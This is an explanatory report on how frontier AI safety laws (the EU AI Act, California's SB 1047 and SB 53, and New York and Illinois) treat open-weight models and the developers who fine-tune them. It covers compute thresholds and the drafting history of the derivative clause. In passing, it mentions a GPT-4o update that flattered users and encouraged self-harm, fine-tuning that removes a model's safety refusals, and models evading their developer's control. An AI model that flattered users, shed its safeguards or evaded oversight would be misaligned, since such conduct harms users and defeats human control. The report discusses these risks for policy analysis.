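# Open-weight models and fine-tuning developers under frontier AI law

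## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and what safety laws ask of developers

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed or debated laws that place safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, including testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. A developer who publishes a model for download has much less control over it than a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access. Other people then change the downloaded model and publish their own versions. Lawmakers and developers therefore argue over whether the duties are a greater burden on those who release openly, and over who is responsible for them once someone else has changed the model.

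What safety laws ask of open-model developers affects a good deal of AI use. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI use but only about four percent of the revenue, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models, and the figures come from Mozilla's own report.

### What a developer releases

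A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's calculation influences the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file, enough hardware and some standard software can run the model.

A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers. The user sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the company's machines compute the answer. Because the company controls this process, it can filter questions and answers, keep logs, bar an abusive customer, or replace the model with a corrected one overnight. An open-weight model runs on the user's machine or on a hosting service the user chooses, and by default the developer sees none of the requests or answers.

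*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, more freedom to customise, the ability to run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and weak monitoring. These properties create both the benefits and the dangers of open models. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to anyone, but also lets a fraudster use it unnoticed.

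Two OpenAI releases show why it matters that developers cannot recall open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot undo the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way because it is an open-weight model. It had over 3 million monthly downloads when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

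*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient of openness that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted chat and API access, to downloadable weights and finally to weights with data and code. A developer can make a model more open over time but can't close it again once it is open. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

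People often call all of these models "open source", but the label is usually wrong by the standards of software. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Nobody can rebuild a model or fully see how it was made from its weights alone, because that takes the training data and the training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, adopted a definition for AI in late 2024 that also requires detailed information about the training data. Few models meet it. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and none of the 40 that were not closed qualified, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Some licences also fail the software standard. Meta, for example, restricted the use of its Llama 2 model by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

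Lawmakers tend to use "open-source" more loosely, for a model whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. They also tend to add their own conditions, as the EU AI Act does for its exemption. A model can therefore be open-weight without being open-source under a given law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that permissive licences leave developers little legal room to forbid dangerous uses, because they grant broad, unconditional rights.

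### How one model becomes another

Developers give a model its general abilities in a long first stage, pre-training, and then refine it. Anyone with the weights can carry on from there. The result is a derivative model. The person or company that trained the starting model is the original developer, and whoever trains it further is the fine-tuning developer. There are four common methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts its weights towards a task, a style or a different readiness to refuse, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.
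- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and shifts the weights towards those that score well, using anything from a small fraction of the original compute to, in some recent reasoning models, an amount of the same order.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and needs next to no compute because nobody trains anything.
- Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so it sets the student's weights and leaves the teacher's alone, at up to about a tenth of the compute that the same ability would otherwise take in the most favourable cases.

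The tenfold saving is an estimate from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The 1% figure for fine-tuning comes from 2023 research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Some fine-tuning uses a larger share, but it stayed below 10% of training compute in the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plot.

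A change that takes little compute can still improve a model substantially. In the 2023 research, most of the improvements developers made after training, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Pistillo and Villalobos find that fine-tuning has a smaller effect on general ability, raising overall performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, only once it reaches 14.4% of the initial compute. The two results are consistent if fine-tuning mostly improves particular skills, and one such skill may be enough for a dangerous use.

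Distillation doesn't require the teacher model's weights. A developer can train a student model on outputs obtained through an API, so closed models can be distilled too. Laws differ on whether a student model counts as a derivative of its teacher.

### Counting compute

A law that covers only the largest models needs a way to pick them out. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to mean a more capable model, so the count serves as a rough stand-in for danger. The usual estimate is:

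training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Making the prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 10^25. The same calculation gives a rough sense of the other two compute levels that matter in law.

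| Training compute | A model of that size | What the level marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 10 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | The European Commission's indication that a model may be general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | A "frontier model" in US state laws and federal bills |

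Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning of that size doesn't cross any threshold on its own, so it matters a great deal whether a law adds the original developer's compute to the fine-tuning developer's.

The formula is only an estimate. Some large models use only part of their parameters on each token, and only that part counts. The formula also gives too low a figure for reinforcement learning, because the model must first generate the text it learns from.

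### Which duties survive release

Of the safety laws' demands on developers, testing is the least affected by releasing a model's weights. A developer can still test a model as thoroughly as it likes before release, but it has more to test for. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced outsider could get an open model to do by fine-tuning it, since users can switch off external filters and train away refusals. After release, the developer can keep testing its own copy, but it cannot correct any problems it finds in the copies that others hold.

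A developer can write, publish and revise a safety plan whether or not it releases a model's weights. But a developer that releases them can't honestly promise to watch for misuse or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Its plan has to rely almost entirely on the decision whether to release, so Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for what counts as a dangerous ability in an open model.

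A duty to report known incidents is workable for the developer of an open-weight model, but a duty to detect them mostly isn't, because the developer has no usage logs to search except from any service it hosts itself. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as monitoring derivatives on public repositories and sharing warnings with other companies, but concede that these don't fully make up for the missing logs.

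Publishing a model's weights makes audits easier, if anything, because outside experts can examine the weights without asking permission. An auditor can still check the company's records and procedures as at any other firm. However, the audit covers only the company, so a regulator learns little from it about what other people have made from the model.

A developer cannot shut down an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The developer can switch off its own servers and ask hosting sites to remove the files, which stops new downloads through those channels. But existing copies keep working, and Kapoor and colleagues note that users can share them directly with each other even if the developer objects.

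Liability rules require developers to pay for harm after it happens. Open developers can pay like anyone else, but they lack some of the means closed developers have to limit their liability, such as cutting off a customer at the first sign of abuse. Ordinary tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, already covers some of these cases. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), it covers carelessness, including failure to prevent foreseeable crimes by others, but nobody can enforce it before a model is released.

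### How a law can weigh more on open developers

A law can treat open models differently by naming them, either to set tighter rules, as *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends, or to exempt them. Explicit burdens are easy to spot and have been uncommon. Bommasani and colleagues observed in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024) that most proposals and regulations do not mention open models by name.

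A law that applies the same rules to all developers can still require control that open developers lack. If a law required every developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, a closed developer could comply by building a shutdown mechanism, but for an open developer the requirement would amount to a ban on release. In their 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues call such effects "asymmetric compliance burdens", and their main example is liability for whatever a derivative model produces.

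An uneven burden may still be fair if open release adds enough risk to justify it. Much of the dispute is about the size of this "marginal" risk, meaning how much more harm an open model makes possible than closed models, or older tools such as search engines, already do. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found quite limited evidence for it, but they were writing about much weaker models, so their finding can't settle the question for current ones.

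Uncertainty about a law can deter developers from releasing a model even if the law turns out to be lenient. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) gives the example of an American bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which raised a possible exemption for "open source foundation models" without defining them. An open developer who misreads such a clause cannot withdraw the model and start again, as a closed developer can. It is hard to know how often this has stopped a release, since there is little record of models that were never released.

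### Who answers for a derivative model

Suppose a company releases a model, a start-up fine-tunes it to give medical advice, and a regulator asks for a safety test of the fine-tuned model. The law has three basic ways to decide who must provide the test.

A safety law can leave the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model. Such developers are few, they usually have money and staff, and they know the underlying model best. But they can't foresee every change others will make to it, or prevent those changes once the weights are released.

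A law can make the fine-tuning developer take over the original company's duties, either at once or when the change is big enough. The fine-tuning developer chose the change and, because it has the weights, can test the result more closely than a customer who fine-tunes through an API. But it may know very little about how the original company trained the model. There are also a great many fine-tuning developers, from multinationals to hobbyists to people who mean harm. The repository Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and Williams and colleagues believe many were modified versions of others.

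The law can also split the duties according to what each party controlled, making the original developer responsible for the model as released and the start-up responsible for its changes. This works only if the original developer passes on enough documentation and someone can tell which stage a fault came from. Open models often go through many rounds of modification in several countries, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, makes accountability harder to establish. A merged model may also have several original developers.

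### Three views of the rules

Some critics argue that frontier laws are unfair to open releases, because duties that assume a developer controls every copy of a model penalise developers simply for publishing. Krikorian adds that revoking access affects only a company's own customers, and that the people its safety case identifies as a risk were never customers.

Others consider the rules proportionate because they target the largest models and mostly require work that any developer can do before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar position, proposing a tiered approach that would allow open release of models that meet testable safety criteria and defer it for those that don't.

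The opposite complaint is that the rules require too little of open releases, because nobody can recall a published model to correct a mistake. *AI Model Registries* argues that regulation should ensure that the safety of open models is verified before deployment, and to higher standards.

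## California's SB 1047 and the original developer's duty for derivatives

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have kept the original developer of a very large model partly responsible for what other people made from it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so none of its rules took effect. His veto reached the Senate on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill's drafts are still useful because they show several answers that legislators tried over seven months to the question of who is responsible for a derivative model.

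### How the derivative clause changed

The bill applied to "covered models", which the introduced version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations or models of similar ability. A "derivative model" was any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only models trained entirely independently.

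The duties to test a model and plan for its safety fell on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model". A company that fine-tuned someone else's model therefore had none of these duties, however much it changed the model. The original developer had to consider what such companies might do. It could escape the heavier duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, and it had to certify this conclusion under penalty of perjury. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

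A developer that couldn't reach that conclusion had to be able to shut down the model, including all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The draft did not specify which person, so a cautious reader could take it to mean anyone who had downloaded the model.

Wiener amended the bill on 20 March. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that version required a developer without a favourable safety determination to take reasonable steps before release to stop anyone from making a derivative that caused a critical harm. The developer also had to place reasonable requirements on anyone developing derivatives. A company selling API access can set such requirements in its customer contracts, but a permissive licence allows few of them.

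The 5 June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the first to move any responsibility to a fine-tuning developer. Under this draft, a model stopped being a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes the reasoning that below this threshold, the original developer did most of the work and so should still bear the consequences. The same amendments limited covered models to those whose training compute cost more than $100 million. They also exempted models under standard open licences from the shutdown rule, by excluding any licence that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately.

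Under the 25% rule, a heavily fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative. But it was a covered model only if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, and the draft did not specify whether the original developer's compute counted towards that total. If that compute didn't count, a large fine-tune could end the original developer's responsibility without making anyone else responsible.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed closing this gap with a fixed compute threshold. Under its analysis for an 18 June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would create a new covered model, with the fine-tuning developer as its developer. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations would remain a derivative of the original. The next version of the bill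 is dated 20 June, and by 19 July the law firm Orrick (2024) was describing the new threshold to clients with no cost condition.

The fixed threshold and the 25% rule are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but they diverge for larger models. If the original was trained with 10^27 FLOP, the 25% rule would have kept its developer responsible until someone fine-tuned the model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the fixed threshold, responsibility moved to the fine-tuner at about an eighth of that amount.

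The last change came in August, when Wiener added a cost condition because start-ups had complained that fine-tuning an open model might make them developers under the bill. In the version dated 22 August, fine-tuning creates a new covered model only if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. By then the bill had also dropped the perjury provision and replaced "reasonable assurance", the standard in the June drafts, with "reasonable care".

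### What the final text required

The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor still set two conditions for an original covered model. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The developer estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

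A "covered model derivative" could be any of four things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had modified after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to a cost condition
- a copy combined with other software.

The definition of a derivative included exact copies. This let the drafters separate the copies a developer runs from the copies on other people's machines, and attach some duties only to the copies the developer controls.

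All four categories required a copy of the original model. A distilled student model is not a copy of its teacher, so it fell outside the definition. A merged model probably qualified as a copy modified without fine-tuning, because merging does not expose the weights to new data.

The bill covered only very large harms, which it called "critical harms." These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating,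 storing, using or releasing the model.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model, prepare for a full shutdown, and write and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and explain how those tests accounted for later modifications. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. It could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

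Not all of these duties stopped at the copies in the developer's hands.

| Duty in the final text | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights against theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Test for what derivatives could do | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Yes |
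| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

The duties in SB 1047 that required continuing control of a model would have applied only to copies the developer controlled. The duties that also covered copies held by others mostly concerned what the developer did before release. The exception was a duty to re-evaluate the model and its safeguards every year, which could have done little about copies already downloaded.

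"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a walkthrough of the bill from its sponsors, explains it as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had met this standard: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer could still lose a case despite careful work or win one despite a poor protocol.

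Only the Attorney General could sue for a breach of the safety duties. The civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one, so the caps were at least $10 million and $30 million for any covered model. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. The civil penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or property theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, says in *Guide to SB 1047* that fines required a violation that caused or materially enabled a critical harm. The bill's text set a lower bar, since it did not require the injury or damage to be catastrophic.

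The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer of an open-weight model therefore could not have used its licence to make people who downloaded the weights liable in its place.

### Either side of the $10 million line

How much fine-tuning $10 million buys depends on the price of computing. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in early 2024. At that price, 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million.

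Suppose a company has published the weights of a covered model, and a medical start-up fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations, for about $700,000. The start-up is far below both the compute and cost thresholds, so it is not a developer under the bill and has no duties, as the sponsors' walkthrough states directly. The original developer is still responsible for having taken reasonable care over what companies like the start-up might do with the model.

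Suppose a drug company fine-tunes the same model with 4 × 10^25 operations, for about $28 million. This exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds, so the bill treats the result as the company's own covered model rather than a derivative of the original. The company must write a protocol, test the model, hire an auditor and decide whether the risk of release is reasonable.

A company that fine-tuned a model had to pass both the cost line and the compute line before it took on duties, although supporters often described the test as cost alone. A company that spent $14 million at the same price would use 2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the $10 million line but under the compute line. It would have no duties, and the original developer would remain responsible for the modified model.

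| Fine-tuning | Cost | Who has the duties for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $0.7 million | The original developer, on the sponsors' reading |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | The original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $28 million | The fine-tuning developer |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP after prices fall by three-quarters | $7 million | Apparently neither |

The last row follows from how the drafters combined the compute and cost thresholds. A fine-tune of 4 × 10^25 operations is too large to count as a derivative, but at $7 million it costs too little to count as a new covered model. This gap would have opened once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, which would require the cost to fall by a little over half from Clark's estimate.

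The first row has a worse problem. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, the July version of the bill counted every copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold as a derivative. In August, the drafters added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. Read literally, the amended bill counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the start-up's model would be neither a covered model nor a derivative.

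This was almost certainly a mistake. It would have released the original developer from responsibility for cheap fine-tuning, which is what most people do and what the clause was largely about. It would also have meant that removing a model's refusals by editing its weights directly created a derivative at any cost, while doing the same thing with $500 of fine-tuning did not. The sponsors' walkthrough defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, also describes fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost.

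A court would probably have tried to read the clause in a way that fixed it, since the bill told courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have had to test for the risks of later modifications and consider whether its own model would "materially enable" a critical harm. That question would still have applied to the original model if a cheaply modified copy had helped someone make a weapon. But developers would have had to decide whether to publish their weights without knowing how a court would read the definition.

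### The case against the bill

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine, or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so a law making the maker liable for it would put the maker in an impossible position. Ng wanted the law to regulate applications instead, because people can say what an application is for and what would count as safe.

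Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, made a similar argument about releasing weights. A developer can test a medical product for its intended use, but a model on its own has no single intended use, and someone can always adapt it to a new one. Howard argued that if developers must show that a model is safe in every later form, they can comply only by not releasing it. He expected such a rule to concentrate powerful AI in a few large companies while doing little for safety.

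The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse, which they couldn't predict. She also objected to the shutdown rule because she thought programmers would hesitate to build on an open model that somebody might later switch off. She worried particularly about university researchers, who depend on open models that they could never afford to train.

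Meta had the most direct commercial interest among the critics because it published the weights of its Llama models. It told Wiener that the bill would discourage open releases by exposing developers to liability for systems that others had changed. Venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill favoured closed models and that its thresholds were too uncertain for start-ups to plan around.

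CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in April that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm rather than the developer, because a developer could not foresee or block every use. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* claimed that the bill would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California, because developers would have to prevent downstream modifications.

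### The case for the bill

Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that it covered very few companies. The sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, no existing model met the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in July 2024. The firm estimated that the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It expected some companies to train models above the compute threshold within a year, but only those able to spend $100 million on one training run. A start-up or university that fine-tuned such a model would nearly always have stayed below the $10 million threshold.

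Supporters of the derivative clause argued that the original developer's duty would mean little without it. If any change to the weights ended the developer's responsibility, anyone could end it with a single day of fine-tuning, and the developer could welcome such changes. Someone who wanted to do harm would not take over the duty to test the modified model. Supporters therefore thought the duty belonged with the company that decided whether to release the model.

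The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter in August 2024. They considered it a bare minimum given the risks, and pointed out that it created no licensing system and left companies to assess their own models. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similarly said that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

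Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. Zvi was dismayed by the June change that limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so increasingly powerful models would escape the law. The developer of a model trained for $90 million might have had no duties under the bill, however capable the model was.

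### Would reasonable care have stopped open release?

Li's objection to the shutdown rule does not fit the final text. A full shutdown covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, and the sponsors confirmed in their walkthrough that it excluded released copies on other people's machines. The objection was more reasonable earlier in the year. In February the rule referred to copies in the possession of "a person". The definition that the Assembly's privacy committee summarised in June still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, although the committee assured open-source developers that their downloads would contain no permanent kill switch.

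The complaint that nobody can certify a general tool against every use also applies more strongly to the first draft, which required a developer to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The final text did not require certainty and covered only catastrophic harms, so a developer did not need to foresee that someone would use its model for fraud, defamation or bad medical advice. The motor manufacturer in Ng's analogy would have had to assess whether its motor made a bomb of mass destruction materially easier to build, which almost no motor does.

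Context Fund's claim overstated the duty. The final text required developers to protect only the copies they controlled against unsafe modifications, and it did not require them to make their published weights impossible to modify.

The critics were right that an original developer had to answer for strangers' changes, but only in the sense that it had to consider them before releasing its model. Its safeguards had to cover derivatives as well as the original, including derivatives made by strangers, and it could not release the model if the risk from them was unreasonable. It was not automatically liable for whatever happened afterwards. If it had tested the model properly and found no serious danger, but turned out to be wrong, it could defend itself by showing the care it had taken. Ordinary negligence law works similarly, but the bill applied the principle before any harm had occurred.

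The burden on open developers would have depended on the test results. If a model gave a trained biologist no real help with a weapon, even after experts had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it on biology, its developer could have published the weights, kept the test records and expected to meet the standard. A closed developer would have had to do nearly the same work, so for a model like this the rule would have burdened open and closed developers about equally.

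Suppose instead that the model gives substantial help once someone has removed its refusals. A closed developer can filter requests about pathogens and offer fine-tuning only to customers it has checked, and it might reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The open developer can't apply either safeguard to downloaded copies. If removing the refusals is cheap, the open developer can argue only that the information is already available to ordinary people, that the model adds little to what other tools provide, or perhaps that the benefits of release make the risk reasonable. If none of these arguments holds, it can't publish the weights.

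The bill would therefore have generally allowed open release but probably barred it for models with certain dangerous abilities, while letting closed developers offer the same abilities behind safeguards. Whether that was unfair depends on the marginal risk of releasing such a model openly. If closed safeguards are easy to get around, or the dangerous knowledge is available elsewhere, the open developer would have lost the right to publish for little gain in safety. The bill accounted for publicly available information but provided no method for comparing the risks of open and closed models.

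One of the four considerations would have required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of developers of comparably powerful models. This could have put open developers at a disadvantage. Most of the companies able to spend $100 million on a training run were closed developers, whose protocols could include monitoring, account bans and quick corrections. An open developer's protocol might have looked inferior just because it lacked these measures. However, a sensible judge could have allowed for the difference, and under the bill the comparison was relevant but not conclusive.

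Uncertainty was probably the bill's greatest burden on open developers. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk", and the first official guidance was not due until January 2027. Closed developers faced the same vague standard, but could withdraw a model if the Attorney General objected. An open developer with lawyers and a large balance sheet might well have kept its weights private when it was unsure whether the risk was unreasonable, even if a court would later have found the release reasonable.

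The duties also had no clear end date for open models. The bill required a developer to file annual compliance statements for as long as its covered model remained in, or available for, public use. The developer of a closed model can end this duty by shutting the model down, but an open-weight model may stay in use for years after its developer has lost interest in it. The drafters may have meant to exclude that case, since they classed other people's copies as derivatives and counted only derivatives the developer controlled, but the wording is unclear.

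The reply that small fine-tuning developers owed nothing was correct and addressed much of what start-ups feared. It didn't address Howard's or Li's concern, because a university laboratory that would never have had to file anything with the Attorney General could still have lost access to a model if the company that trained it decided that publishing the weights was too risky.

### What the veto left undecided

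Newsom said little about this dispute in his veto message. He mainly objected that the bill used cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data.

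The governor's veto message did not mention open-source or open-weight models, or discuss derivatives, fine-tuning or the shutdown rule. Opponents of the derivative clause got the result they wanted, but the governor neither endorsed nor rejected their argument that an original developer can't answer for changes made by strangers.

Newsom's reasons also had conflicting implications for open models. His complaint about deployment was close to Ng's position that the law should regulate applications, which would reduce the burden on a company that only publishes weights. But he also warned about small specialised models, many of which are fine-tuned versions of larger ones. A law that covered them according to their risk could have reached far more fine-tuning developers than SB 1047, including some that the $10 million threshold would have exempted. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California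 should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

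## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to work out how California should regulate the largest models. Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the recommendations in the group's June 2025 report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but they largely decide how much risk is acceptable. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

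### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost. It sets heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The revenue can come from any business, so an advertising or retail company above that threshold that trains a frontier model is a large frontier developer even if it gives the model away.

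The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

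| Duty in SB 53 | Which frontier developers have it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | All |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers | All |
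| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | Those above $500 million |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Those above $500 million |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Those above $500 million |

The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include them in a model card, a document that many developers already publish with their models.

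The frontier AI framework is the company's safety plan. It must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and decides whether to deploy a model. The law sets no standard for these decisions. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) said that developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

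Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. A smaller frontier developer must still publish its seven items and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't, though its employees can sue over retaliation.

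The Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 only if a developer failed to publish a required document, failed to report an incident, made a false statement or broke its own framework. If someone uses a published model in an attack, SB 53 doesn't make the developer pay for the damage. Victims can still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves unchanged.

### How the duties apply to published weights

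Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under California's SB 53, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. An open developer must therefore publish a transparency report on the day of release, as a closed developer must. After release, few of the law's requirements depend on the developer controlling copies that other people hold.

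The security part of the framework, for example, covers only "unreleased model weights". The law also has no shutdown requirement. According to the committee's earlier analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July draft would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. The final text dropped even this disclosure requirement.

A developer must report incidents it discovers but has no separate duty to look for them. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights is reportable if it causes death or injury. A permissive licence authorises modification in advance, so this category would seldom apply to an open model. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable whoever caused it, if the harm pertains to one of the developer's frontier models. The text is unclear on whether a stranger's derivative is still one of the original developer's models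 for this purpose.

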